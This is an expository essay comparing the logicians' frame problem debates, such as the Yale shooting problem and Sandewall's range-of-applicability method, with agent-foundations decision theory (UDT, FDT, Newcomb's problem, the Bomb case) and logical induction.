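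Dai later came to think that his theory had raised more questions than it answered. Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, wrote that MIRI had perhaps made a mistake by presenting FDT, which he called its variant of UDT, as a clear advance. Academic philosophers might have taken more interest in the message that decision theory is harder than anyone had realised. He was "really not sure" whether UDT was even on the right track, and had mostly stopped working on decision theory. Among the problems he listed were these:

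- **Values about oneself.** UDT agents have preferences about the history of the world as a whole. People also care about what happens to them in particular. If someone is about to be copied, such values change at the moment of copying, because each copy then cares about itself.
- **Commitment races.** An agent can gain by committing itself before it thinks about what its opponent will do. If both agents see this, each has a reason to commit hastily.
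- **Observers.** UDT turns disputes about what to infer from one's own existence into differences of preference. Dai asked whether that is correct, and where such preferences would come from.
- **Human decisions.** A UDT agent has access to its own source code and can treat its connection to other agents as a mathematical question. People cannot do this, so it is unclear how they should apply the theory.

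Another item on the list counts against judging a theory by how well its followers do. Imagine a population of 90% UDT agents and 10% CDT agents, who meet in random pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma without knowing which kind they face. The UDT agents cooperate and the CDT agents defect. With the payoffs used earlier, a UDT agent averages 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and a CDT agent averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. A UDT agent could not get 2.8 by defecting, because the other UDT agents would defect too and everyone would get 1. The UDT agents therefore make the best choice open to them but still earn less than agents who follow the supposedly inferior theory.

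Logical updatelessness, which Demski and Garrabrant also list as open, is the problem of combining UDT with uncertainty about mathematics. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with a distant digit of π and asks for money if the digit is odd. An updateless agent should decide as if it had not yet calculated the digit. But it needs some mathematics to reason at all, and nobody has worked out how much of what it knows it should ignore.

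*UDT1.01 The Story So Far* identifies a further obstacle, the number of policies. An agent that has two actions and receives one of two possible observations at each of ten steps could find itself in any of 1,023 situations, so it has 2^1023 policies to compare, a number with 308 digits. There is no general shortcut, because for any policy one can invent a world that rewards that policy and punishes all others. According to the post, earlier research stalled here because it tried to cover every world in which others can predict the agent. To make progress, researchers would have to restrict the kinds of world they consider. The post therefore returns to the simpler UDT of 2009 and looks for a policy that cannot be improved by changing any single choice. A computer might be able to calculate such a policy, but the policy would not guarantee the kind of coordination that the labelled copies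 need.

Other responses have redescribed the problem or added new cases. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes that paying in these puzzles is cooperation with one's past self and has nothing to do with decision theory. This gives the same recommendations and may make them easier to accept, but it does not settle how logical counterfactuals work. In *Weird Random Newcomb Problem*, Omega selects a program at random. Beforehand, an agent has no reason to prefer any policy, because Omega is equally likely to select a program with the opposite one. If the agent learns that Omega has selected its own program, it would like to earn the reward, but doing so means giving up some reward in the case where Omega selects its opposite. No later work appears to have settled the problems on Dai's list.

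### Comparison with the frame problem repairs

The parallels with the 1980s are again inferences. Chronological minimization got the shooting story right and the murder mystery wrong, so it differed from earlier methods without being more general. Dai's 2010 correction, UDT1.1, is more like Lifschitz's pointwise circumscription, which includes ordinary circumscription as a special case. The behaviour of an agent using the original UDT amounts to a policy, and UDT1.1 compares that policy with all the others.

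FDT does not extend the range further. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that selects policies, which matters in some problems with several agents. Their published equation selects single actions, so it seems to need Dai's correction to handle the labelled copies. Their main contribution was to state the ideas in Pearl's notation, so that philosophers could see exactly where FDT and CDT differ.

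UDT also shares a weakness with Shoham's preference logics, which accepted almost any ordering of models and so gave no reason to choose one. In early discussions, one contributor complained that an agent that adopts the best strategy in advance is consistent almost by definition. UDT takes as given a description of the possible worlds and of what depends on the agent's choice in each, although producing that description is most of the work.

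Reiter's successor-state axioms also depend on the theory's author, who must supply a list of effects. A mechanical procedure can then produce the axioms from that list, and for a small domain anyone could check whether the list was complete. FDT has no corresponding procedure for producing its graph.

The puzzle of the labelled copies worked most like the logicians' puzzles. Nobody disputed that the copies should choose differently, and Dai could show step by step that his theory prevented them from doing so. Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging are less decisive as tests. A critic can defend CDT by denying that an agent should take one box or pay Omega, whereas hardly anyone defended circumscription by denying that Fred should die.

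## Who decides the right answer to a puzzle

Patrick Hayes agreed that Fred should die, but not that a logic ought to prove it from the usual axioms. He said so in Erik Sandewall's electronic newsletter in January 1998, almost thirty years after he and McCarthy had introduced the frame problem. Several researchers answered within days, and their argument shows how the logicians decided what counted as a right answer. Experts on Newcomb's problem, by contrast, disagree about the answer itself.

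### What the axioms leave out

Hayes (1998) wrote that the Yale shooting problem "doesn't seem to me to be a problem." He read the axioms as describing three events with an unusual outcome, and the logic leaves open whether the second or the third event was the unusual one. In his view, people object only because the second event is named "wait" and the third "shoot". If the shooting came second and the waiting third, they would happily call the second event abnormal.

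That goes too far, since one of the axioms describes what happens when someone shoots a loaded gun. But no axiom mentions waiting, and Hayes based a better objection on this gap two days later, when he and Shanahan argued about what the story was for (Shanahan and Hayes 1998).

Murray Shanahan, who worked on robots that reason in logic, used separate names for the story and the difficulty it exposes. He called the story the Yale shooting scenario. It is an example of the "Hanks-McDermott problem", a difficulty that arises in certain approaches to the frame problem. Any solution to the frame problem should handle the scenario, and Shanahan found it interesting because several early attempts could not.

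Hayes replied that "the Yale shooting scenario" could mean either a real event with guns and bullets or the usual set of axioms. He agreed that a theory should be able to describe the real event. But he argued that if a description gives no information about waiting, we should conclude that anything might have happened during the wait.

Hayes imagined a gun that fires only while its wick is wet with acetone. Acetone evaporates, so this gun normally unloads itself if left for long enough. It still satisfies the usual axioms, because loading makes it ready to fire and firing it when it is ready kills. The model in which Fred survives correctly describes what happens with such a gun. Someone could build one, so a logic should not rule it out. Hayes argued that to derive Fred's death, we need a further axiom that this gun is not of that kind.

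Hayes considered the claim that waiting leaves an ordinary gun loaded about as secure a piece of common sense as one could wish for. But we know it because we know that guns are made of metal and that a bullet cannot pass through a solid wall. We would lose that confidence if the gun were made of paper and the bullet of ice. He wanted researchers to write down this sort of knowledge instead of looking for a general principle about change.

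A defender of default reasoning can reply that defaults are meant for people who lack such knowledge. Someone who has heard nothing about acetone can assume that the gun stays loaded, and drop the assumption on learning about the wick. Hanks and McDermott complained that the logics failed to support even this assumption. The acetone gun shows that the assumption is a substantial claim about guns, though it does not answer their complaint. Reiter's successor-state axiom for Loaded states the claim explicitly, since it implies that waiting does not unload the gun. Hayes's gun would need a different axiom.

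### Actions and beliefs about the past

Hector Geffner, who worked on causal default reasoning, argued against the survival model without relying on how guns work. In the newsletter (Geffner and Sandewall 1998), he cited a principle from control theory that actions cannot affect the past. He extended it to beliefs, arguing that an action from outside the model should not change what we believe about earlier times. If the story stops after the wait, minimizing abnormality leads us to believe that the gun is loaded. If we add the shot, we lose that belief, so the shot has changed what we believe about the moment before it.

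Hayes answered that events change our beliefs about the past all the time. If we find a hot cup of coffee in an empty house, we infer that someone was there recently. If someone takes a loaded gun behind a curtain and it later fails to fire, we infer that it was unloaded there.

David Poole and Judea Pearl soon joined the discussion begun by Geffner and Shanahan (1998) in *Discussion about Ontologies for actions and change*, and sided with Geffner. Geffner, Poole and Pearl all distinguished actions from observations. If you drop a cup and see it break, you learn that it was fragile from seeing it break, not from dropping it. In Pearl's example, you pour water on a driveway. You know why the driveway is wet, so you should not infer that it has been raining.

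Sandewall used a version of the stolen car problem to describe how observations should change beliefs about the past. A car is left in a car park for three nights, and nobody can remove it by day. By default, we believe it is still there. If we learn that it has gone, we conclude that it disappeared on one of the three nights. If we then learn that guards watched the car park on the first and third nights, we conclude that it disappeared on the second.

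Hayes doubted that the distinction between acting and observing was coherent, because people constantly monitor what they are doing. In the issue by Hayes and Sandewall (1998), he described a mugger who grabs you from behind in New York. Your model of the street did not include the mugger, but his action changes your belief that you were alone.

Geffner's side had the better argument about Fred. In each of Hayes's examples, somebody notices something (the coffee, the misfire or the knife). In the Yale story, nobody observes whether Fred survives, so there is no evidence that the gun was unloaded.

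Pearl wrote that actions don't change our beliefs about the past "unless the acting agent is part of our model," an exception that matters more for embedded agents. If the model includes the agent's motives and limitations, an action is evidence about the past like any other event. Pearl also credited Bertrand Russell with the idea that causality and action would lose their meaning in a model of the entire universe, because nothing would be left outside it to manipulate it.

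Embedded agents have this difficulty. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has modelled the agent, so it is unclear whether the agent may treat its choice as coming from outside. CDT agents treat it that way, but EDT and FDT agents do not. The logicians could agree about Fred without settling this, because nothing in the story predicts whether the shooter will fire.

### No data on common sense

A few months earlier, Hayes had raised a more general worry in a panel discussion, recorded in *NRAC Panel Discussion on Theory Evaluation*. The chair, Leora Morgenstern, asked what makes a theory of action or default reasoning a good one. Hayes replied that researchers first had to decide what they expected such theories to do. For 25 years, he said, they had relied on a vague sense of what was reasonable. He added that linguists at least had some statistics about which sentences native speakers find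 grammatical, while his own field had no "hard data" about common sense.

He also doubted that an example alone could test a logic. When a formalization gives an unintuitive answer, the axioms may be at fault, and a more ingenious author might have got the right answer from the same logic. He extended this doubt to the standard argument for nonmonotonic logic, in which you assume that a car works until you hear that it has no petrol. Most researchers took this to mean that the reasoning is nonmonotonic, but he suggested that you might delete the old assumption as part of understanding the new sentence, then reason monotonically from what is left.

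Shanahan proposed a more practical test, which was whether a robot using the formalism did what it was supposed to. Sandewall wanted to compare each logic with a precise definition of its intended conclusions, and leave psychologists to find out whether people would draw the same ones. Hayes thought the psychologists' work had to come first. Without it, he said, studying the formalisms was "just an exercise in pure mathematics."

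The lack of data did little harm in the case of Fred, because even the field's sharpest critic agreed that an ordinary gun would still be loaded.

### How philosophers answer Newcomb's problem

According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 1,071 philosophers answered a question about Newcomb's problem. Of these, 39% accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes, 31% favoured one box, and 31% gave some other answer. The figures add up to more than 100% because respondents could choose more than one answer. Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer.

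Specialists agree more with one another, but most disagree with the people who developed FDT. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a LessWrong post about the survey, reports that 73% of the 48 decision theorists who answered favoured taking two boxes and 21% favoured taking one. In the post's comparison of specialisms, which covers a narrower group of departments, one-boxers outnumbered two-boxers only among specialists in aesthetics (14 people) and in Greek and Roman philosophy (17 people).

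The post calls decision theorists "astonishingly wrong" on the ground that one-boxers get more money, and it ranks the specialisms by how strongly they prefer two boxes. It does not treat the specialists' majority as evidence for two-boxing. Judging experts by their answer to a question can be reasonable, but only if one has independent grounds for thinking which answer is right.

Published arguments are better evidence than the survey that both camps accept the story as told, since some survey respondents may doubt that such a predictor could exist. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz takes both boxes even when they are transparent. He accepts that almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars and that most people who take both leave with $1,000, but he denies that this makes it rational to take one box.

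### The payoff test

Yudkowsky and Soares judge a decision theory by how much utility its followers obtain. Their reasoning resembles an old objection to CDT, known as "Why ain'cha rich?": if two-boxers are so rational, why do they leave with so little money? *Newcomb University*, a dialogue about Newcomb's problem, cites David Lewis's 1981 discussion of this objection.

Some academic philosophers have tried to make payoffs the standard too. According to *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a collection of essays, Greene proposes a "success-first" approach, which judges decision theories by how effectively they bring about what is ultimately valuable. When applied to people's dispositions to choose, this approach favours taking one box, even when both boxes are transparent.

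The test needs a restriction because someone could reward or punish agents for the theory they follow. Suppose a tyrant burns everyone who follows FDT. FDT agents then do badly whatever they choose, but this hardly shows they choose badly. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim that FDT is superior only in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor cares only about how many boxes the agent takes, not why.

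Schwarz, who had refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, objected that the result depends on which agents we compare. With transparent boxes and a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the payoffs are:

| Agents compared | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Those who see a million | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Those who see an empty box | $0 | $1,000 |
| All who face the predictor, on average | $990,000 | $11,000 |

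Two-boxers always get $1,000 more than one-boxers in the same situation. One-boxers do better on average because they are much more likely to find a million dollars in the box. Schwarz thinks the better test of a theory is how well it does across many decision problems, no matter how the agent came to face them. He admits that he cannot prove this to someone who prefers to count how often each kind of agent gets into each situation.

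Schwarz makes the same objection to the definition of fairness. A defender of CDT can call Newcomb's problem unfair because the outcome depends partly on what is already in the box, which the agent cannot control. A defender of EDT can say that an outcome depends on an action if the action is evidence for it, and EDT will often do best by that standard. Schwarz could not find a definition of fairness that favours FDT without assuming something FDT's opponents reject.

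Schwarz's own verdicts are as firm as those of FDT's supporters. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and you are certain that nobody will ever blackmail you again. An FDT agent refuses, because agents who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz calls refusing insane, since you are already being blackmailed and cannot choose not to be. But he grants that "neither of us can prove that their judgement is right from neutral premises."

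In another of his cases, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows they would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. An FDT agent in his position reasons that if FDT's answer were "no", his father would probably have decided against children too, and he might never have been born. So he has children and is miserable. A CDT agent treats his father's choice as settled, has no children and is happier.

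A commenter on Schwarz's blog replied that the case is inconsistent if father and son are certain to choose alike, because every earlier ancestor would need the same reason for having children. If they are only likely to choose alike, the commenter argued, the FDT agent is more likely to exist, which counts in FDT's favour. Schwarz said he had meant the uncertain version and still saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in it. The discussion of *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* includes the opposite view, that a winning agent would have children. Both sides had calculated payoffs but disagreed about whether to count people who might never have existed.

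### The Bomb case

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill argued that FDT does badly on the payoff test itself. He proposed a principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, that he thought any decision theory should satisfy. Under this principle, if you are certain what state the world is in and what each action would give you, you should take the action that gives you the most.

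His counterexample has two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated you. If she predicted that you would take Right, she put a bomb in Left; if she predicted that you would take Left, she put nothing in it. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion (10^24) cases. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

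CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent considers what the simulation would have done if its decision procedure had produced a different output. If we value its life at $1,000,000, as Yudkowsky and Soares did for the hitchhiker in the desert, the average losses are:

- Procedure that takes Left: $1,000,000 / 10^24 = $10^(−18)
- Procedure that takes Right: $100

So the agent takes Left and burns to death. On this calculation, paying would be better only if burning to death were worse than losing 10^26 dollars. Most people find the choice absurd, because the agent can see the bomb and could avoid it for $100.

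Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft, defended taking Left. He judges a policy by its expected value before the agent has seen anything, using the probabilities given in the problem. By those probabilities, an agent disposed to take Left will almost certainly find no bomb and save $100. He compared the unlucky agent who does find one to a gambler who takes a bet at excellent odds and loses, since losing does not show that taking the bet was a mistake. But the agent in front of the bomb can still take Right, whereas the gambler has nothing left to decide once the dice have fallen. The two cases are alike only if we treat the agent's decision as already made when the predictor ran her simulation, and MacAskill denies that it was.

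Demski also thinks that a decision problem should always come with a definite procedure for putting agents into it, which he calls its "construction", and that we should judge agents by how well they do under the whole procedure. In Bomb, the construction includes the predictor and her error rate. If MacAskill had said only that one box holds a bomb and the other costs $100, an FDT agent would have taken Right, the $100 box. Unlike CDT and EDT agents, an FDT agent distinguishes this simpler problem from Bomb.

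MacAskill objected that judging by prior probabilities gives silly results. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but have now tasted both and prefer hummus. He argued that you should still choose avocado if you judge by your prior. Demski replied that the policy with the highest prior expected value is to eat whichever you turn out to like, so you should choose hummus. This answers the sandwich objection but not Bomb, where, unlike in the sandwich case, the setup depends on a prediction of what you would choose.

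Another commenter noticed that MacAskill had not specified what the simulation sees. If it sees no bomb in Left, the best policy is to take Left when there is no bomb and Right when there is one. The predictor then nearly always leaves the box empty, and an agent who sees a bomb knows that the predictor has made a mistake and pays the $100 to take Right. UDT gives the common-sense answer in this version.

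If the simulation does see a bomb, an agent who sees one cannot tell whether it is the simulation or the real person. Someone who cares only about himself could reason that his choice does not matter to him if he is the simulation and that Left will kill him if he is real, and so take Right. UDT cannot represent this kind of selfishness, which Dai listed as an open problem. The commenter thought this was a problem for applying UDT to people, but not for designing an AI, which need not have selfish values. Another participant replied that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening his eyes. But if he has not made that commitment, it is hard to say why he should act as though he had.

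### When the theory gives no definite answer

MacAskill also argued that FDT often leaves it unclear what an agent should do, which would make the theory impossible to score by payoffs. In his example, Scots tend to take one box, the English tend to take two, and the predictor looks only at nationality. She is not running the agent's algorithm, so an FDT agent should apparently take both boxes, even though taking one box in Newcomb's problem was a large part of the motivation for the theory.

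Demski suggested that FDT's supporters might accept two-boxing when the prediction is this crude. He also said he was happy to treat such cases as extra requirements for an account of logical counterfactuals. This makes sense as a research plan, but Hanks and McDermott's warning applies to it. If researchers adjust the counterfactuals until the agent takes one box, that choice is no longer evidence that the counterfactuals are right.

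For MacAskill, the difficulty remains even when the predictor runs a simulation, because he doubts that there is a fact about which algorithm a physical object runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same there as here, the calculator computes the negative of each sum. If it means the opposite, the calculator computes the same sums as ours in a different notation. Both descriptions fit the machinery equally well. Demski accepted that this was a serious challenge, but he thought we also need facts about computation to explain consciousness, so the problem is not unique to FDT.

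Later contributions have not brought the two sides together. LessWrong contributors published further defences of FDT in 2021, 2022 and 2025. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) criticises FDT again. Supporters of FDT often claim that CDT agents must also imagine impossibilities, because in a deterministic world they consider actions they were never going to take. The critic replies that a CDT agent can imagine different initial conditions along with the different action, so it never has to suppose anything impossible. A few days later, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* described the debate as an impasse in which neither side will give up its intuitions.

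### Whether payoffs provide a common standard

The disagreement about Newcomb's problem differs in kind from the one about Fred. Hayes and his critics agreed about what happens when someone waits with an ordinary loaded gun, but disputed whether the axioms contained enough information to derive it. In Newcomb's problem, the two sides can agree about the predictor, the boxes and what each kind of agent will earn, and still disagree about what to choose. Adding detail to the story would not help Schwarz and Yudkowsky agree, although it would have helped Hayes.

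Supporters of FDT have a strong reply, which is that decision theorists can calculate payoffs, whereas the logicians had only their intuitions about guns, as Hayes complained. Both sides agree that one-boxers earn far more on average. On this view, payoffs are a better standard than the logicians' common sense, and two-boxers refuse to judge by them.

But nobody disputes the two-boxers' calculation either. It holds the contents of the box fixed. To choose between the calculations, we have to decide whether to let the contents vary with the agent's choice, and CDT and FDT disagree about that.

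Demski argues for FDT without assuming its side of this dispute. If a CDT agent could choose which decision procedure to use in future problems, it would often choose FDT, because this would cause future predictors to treat it better. An FDT agent would keep FDT. So CDT fails by its own standard in many cases where FDT passes. But the argument covers only predictions that the agent can still influence. As Soares and Fallenstein observed, a CDT agent has no such reason to change if someone has already copied its code.

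MacAskill accepts that it can be good to be the sort of person who cooperates, but denies that this makes cooperation the right act. He would use causal decision theory to evaluate people and rules as well as acts, so he can say that betraying one's partner in a prisoner's dilemma is the right act even though it is best to be the sort of person who would not do it. Demski rejects this separation because he thinks the best decision procedure should lead to the best acts. Calculating payoffs cannot settle the disagreement, because both men may agree on the payoffs of every act and procedure.

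The two sides are closer on how to design an agent, which is also the more relevant question for agent foundations. Schwarz grants that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime, in a world like ours, if they followed FDT. But he would rather build a CDT agent that cares about others and is too proud to give in to blackmail. It would cooperate with its copy and refuse to pay a blackmailer, though it would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Which design does better depends on the situations the agent will meet.

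Payoffs can settle such a design question once someone has specified those situations and their probabilities. In Dai's mixed population, for example, the CDT agents earned more than the UDT agents. An engineer also cannot ignore unfair situations if the agent is likely to meet them. MacAskill says that if people burned FDT followers at the stake, he would want his child to follow any other theory. Demski conceded that Yudkowsky and Soares should have defined a precise setting in which their claim holds. He proposed single-player games, drawn as a tree of choices and chance events, in which the best policy is the one with the highest expected payoff at the start. Unfair problems cannot arise there because the tree cannot represent a reward for following a particular theory.

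People already agree on the right answers to the five-and-ten problem and Dai's labelled copies, which are outside the dispute, so they can test a theory against those answers, as they can with Fred.

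## From single examples to general theorems

When researchers agree on the right answer to a story, they can reject a theory that gets it wrong, but a theory that gets it right may still fail on the next story. Erik Sandewall, a computer scientist at Linköping University in Sweden, thought that testing on examples could never rule this out, and in the early 1990s he worked out a different method.

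### Sandewall's objections to testing by example

Sandewall set out his objections in *Methodology of Research on Reasoning about Actions and Change* (November 1997), a discussion published in the field's electronic news journal. He wrote that getting examples right proves nothing, just as running a program on a few toy inputs does not prove it correct.

He also thought the cycle of counterexamples and repairs would never converge, because the data were unreliable. People agree about what follows in a simple scenario but agree less often as scenarios become more complicated, so somebody can always propose a new counterexample.

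The history of the Yale shooting problem supports the first objection better than the second. Repairs that had worked on Fred failed on the stolen car and the murder mystery, but both were simple stories with agreed answers. The second objection fits decision theory better. Everyone agrees on taking the ten-dollar bill, but people disagree about Newcomb's problem. In MacAskill's Bomb, supporters of the theory being tested defend an answer that most people find absurd.

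A fixed set of tests is better than single examples, especially if someone else collected it, because the theorist then cannot choose only the convenient cases. In *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite*, Schubert (1994) applied his version of explanation closure to about a dozen problems that Sandewall had collected. Passing every test in such a set still does not guarantee success on problems outside it.

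### Proving a method correct for a whole class

Sandewall's alternative was to choose a precisely defined class of problems and prove that a method gives the right conclusions for every problem in it. In the online version of the panel discussion that Morgenstern chaired, he described the work as a loop:

1. Define an ontology, meaning a model of what the world is like. In a very simple one, the world moves from state to state and nothing changes unless an action changes it. Leave indirect effects, simultaneous actions and surprises for later.
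2. Define a logical language for describing such worlds. Each description then has a set of intended models, the courses of events that it is supposed to allow.
3. Define methods of entailment. Each method selects some of the models that classical logic allows, such as those in which changes happen as late as possible.
4. Find each method's range of applicability, the conditions under which the models it selects are exactly the intended ones.
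5. Implement the method, for example as a form of circumscription. A correct implementation has the same range of applicability as the method.
6. Once steps 2 to 5 are well understood, add something new to the ontology and return to step 2.

In Sandewall's loop, researchers make the world more complicated after a method succeeds, whereas in the puzzle cycle they change the logic after it fails. Sandewall also insisted that the intended models be defined without mentioning minimization, because otherwise researchers would be judging minimization by a standard that already assumed it.

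Sandewall applied the method to several existing logics in *The Range of Applicability of Nonmonotonic Logics for the Inertia Problem* (1993) and developed it at length in his book *Features and Fluents* (1994). In *The Event Calculus Assessed* (2001), Brandano used the book's classification to assess a logic that Murray Shanahan had designed without it.

Shanahan's logic, the Full Event Calculus, records which events happen and which facts they start or stop. It assumes that the only events are those the description mentions, and that actions have only the effects the description gives them. It makes these assumptions separately, before combining them with axioms under which facts persist until something ends them. A reasoner therefore cannot avoid one abnormality by inventing another, the move that let Fred survive in the original problem.

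Brandano proved that this logic is correct for a class called Ksp-IA. The letters stand for the following conditions:

| Letter | Condition |
|---|---|
| K | The description says accurately and completely what each action does |
| s | It gives the complete initial state |
| p | It gives no information about any later state |
| I | Time runs in whole-number steps, and facts persist unless an action affects them |
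| A | Actions may have effects that are not fully determined |

The proof works forward through time, showing that the logic and the intended models agree at every step. They agree at the start because the description supplies the initial facts. While no action is taking place, the logic's axioms and the intended models both leave every fact unchanged. When an action occurs, in both it has the effects in the description if its preconditions hold, and otherwise nothing changes.

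According to Brandano, Sandewall's book places the Yale shooting problem in a smaller class, in which the effects of actions are fully determined. The class requires a complete initial state, so the story must specify whether the gun was loaded at the start. Because this class lies inside Ksp-IA, the theorem implies that Fred dies. The theorem also covers every other story in the class.

The murder mystery is outside the class. We learn at the end that Fred is dead, which violates condition p, and we do not know whether the gun was loaded at the start, which violates condition s. The stolen car also violates p, because we learn later that it has gone. Researchers had found by trial and error that methods which work for prediction may fail when a story includes a later fact. With a range-of-applicability theorem, a user can know in advance which stories a method is guaranteed to handle. The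 method may still handle others, since Brandano proved only that the logic works inside the class.

Condition K is demanding because someone must already have written down everything that each action does. The theorem guarantees the right conclusions from that complete description but does not supply the description. It therefore does not address Hayes's complaint that the usual axioms don't cover waiting.

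Other theorems compared the repairs with one another. Grünwald (1997) restated much of the field's work in terms of causal networks. He argued that Baker's method and a version of chronological minimization could both be seen as approximations to a single causal theory. He gave a theorem stating when Baker's method agrees with the causal theory and a counterexample where it does not. This bears on whether causal information was necessary, because although Baker never mentioned causes, his method seems to have worked to the extent that it approximated a causal theory.

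### Morgenstern's questions and Hayes's account of drift

Morgenstern also asked her panel what makes a theory last, and whether the theories that last are the good ones. She wanted examples of good theories the field had dropped and bad ones it had kept. She thought that after two or three decades of "much churning out of new theories", researchers had hardly examined the theories they had. She also asked whether the philosophy of science could help. For instance, she asked whether her field contained what Imre Lakatos called progressive research programmes or degenerating ones.

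Sandewall thought the results that counted in the long run were proven ranges of applicability and proven ways to turn logical descriptions into efficient programs. David Poole, another panellist, asked whether he could teach a representation to cynical undergraduates without squirming, and how many practical problems it could solve.

Hayes cited the situation calculus, which he had helped to create, as an example of a bad theory that had lasted. He argued that the everyday world is not a series of snapshots linked by actions. Describing a growing plant in this notation requires an action called "grow", even though plants grow without anyone acting.

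He then described a loop he thought his field tended to fall into. Researchers start with a genuine problem and make some progress by inventing a formalism. The formalism turns out not to fit the original goal, so they begin to study the formalism and then its failings. Eventually the research "detaches itself completely from the original goal and becomes an end in itself." He believed the frame problem and the Yale shooting problem were artificial difficulties that arose only because people used the situation calculus.

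Two replies in ETAI (1997), the newsletter of the *Electronic Transactions on Artificial Intelligence*, cast doubt on this example. Shanahan pointed out that the frame problem also arises in the event calculus and in other notations with very different accounts of time. Reiter added that planning programs avoid the problem only because they assume complete information about the world. He challenged Hayes to produce a theory of planning with incomplete information that did not require solving the frame problem. A robot needs sensors because it lacks complete information, so the problem was not just a product of one notation.

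Hayes also offered Sandewall's method as an example of drift. The method starts from a definition meant to capture our intuitions about inertia and indirect effects, but Hayes thought people have intuitions about tables, liquids and lies, not about such technical terms. Sandewall replied that control engineers use the concept of a state all the time without consulting common sense, and that his own group needed such models to design unmanned aircraft. This is a good answer if the aim is to build machines, but it does not help someone who wants to understand common sense, and Sandewall admitted that he knew of no credible method for that.

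Agent foundations is open to the same criticism. Nobody plans to build an agent that chooses between banknotes by searching for proofs in Peano arithmetic, so critics could call the five-and-ten problem an artefact of agents that reason this way. Researchers can reply as Shanahan did. The difficulty with actions an agent does not take also arises when the agent uses probabilities, and in learning agents that do not explore. This suggests that the problem does not come from the formalism alone, but it leaves open how much a solution would help with the original goal of aligning real machines.

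### The sense in which the frame problem is solved

In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Shanahan calls the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved". He counts a solution as full only if it also handles simultaneous actions, effects that are not fully determined, continuous change and indirect effects. Several methods now do this well enough for research on logic-based AI, though people are still improving and extending them.

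Shanahan does not claim that anyone has solved the philosophers' wider problem of which beliefs to reconsider. Suppose a robot takes a cup from a cupboard. Most symbolic programs update the facts that the action is expected to change, such as the cup's location, and leave the rest alone. McDermott called this the "sleeping dog" strategy. If there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too, but the robot may still have it recorded as being in the cupboard.

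The law of inertia also depends on a sensible choice of properties. Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Turning off the fridge therefore changes a fact about every particle. A logician can describe this effect in one short axiom, so it doesn't block the technical solution. But that solution doesn't explain why we should reason about colours and locations and ignore fridgeons.

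The field did leave lasting products. Reiter's successor-state axioms became the foundation of Golog, a programming language for robots, and Mikhail Soutchanski reported in ETAI's *News Journal on Reasoning about Actions and Change* (1997) that a version of Golog was already controlling a robot. The event calculus and the action languages of Gelfond and Lifschitz also survived, and Gelfond described logic programs that provably yield the same conclusions as some of those languages. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński call the frame problem a major impetus for nonmonotonic reasoning, which people later used for database queries and search problems.

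### Logical induction

The best-known general theorem in agent foundations concerns belief. A mathematician can be fairly confident of a statement she has not yet proved. Standard probability theory does not allow this, because it requires her to be certain of every logical consequence of her axioms. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues replaced that requirement with one that a limited reasoner can meet.

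They treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of $0.70 corresponds to a probability of 70%. The set-up has these parts:

- A deductive process publishes a growing list of proved sentences, which is finite on any given day.
- The market sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence each day.
- A trader buys and sells shares according to a fixed strategy. The amounts must vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price cannot make a trader switch suddenly from buying to selling.
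- A world is plausible on a given day if it assigns true or false to every sentence in a way that fits the sentences proved so far.

A trader's holdings in a plausible world are worth its cash plus the value its shares would have in that world. The trader exploits the market if this total, across all days and plausible worlds, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy exploits it. A strategy is efficiently computable if the time needed to work out the trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

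Suppose a program can quickly write down a list of provable sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, but their proofs take a long time to find. The proof of φₙ appears on day 2ⁿ, and the market prices each sentence at $0.50 until then.

A trader who buys a share in a new sentence every day does not exploit this market. By day 1,024, he has spent $512, and only ten of his sentences have been proved. If the others were all false, he would have lost $512 − $10 = $502. All the shares will eventually pay out, but his possible loss keeps growing in the meantime.

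A more patient trader buys one share and waits for the proof before buying another. She buys φ₁ on day 1, φ₂ on day 2 when the first proof appears, φ₃ on day 4, and so on. She never has more than $0.50 at risk, and each proof earns her $0.50. By day 1,024, she has made $5 in every plausible world. Her profit can grow without limit, so she exploits the market and the market fails the criterion.

The market therefore cannot leave these prices at $0.50. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, for any efficiently computable list of provable sentences, the price of φₙ on day n approaches $1 as n grows. In the example, the market eventually prices each new sentence near $1 long before its proof appears. If the price were below $0.99 on infinitely many days, a trader could buy on those days, wait for the proofs, and make at least a cent each time.

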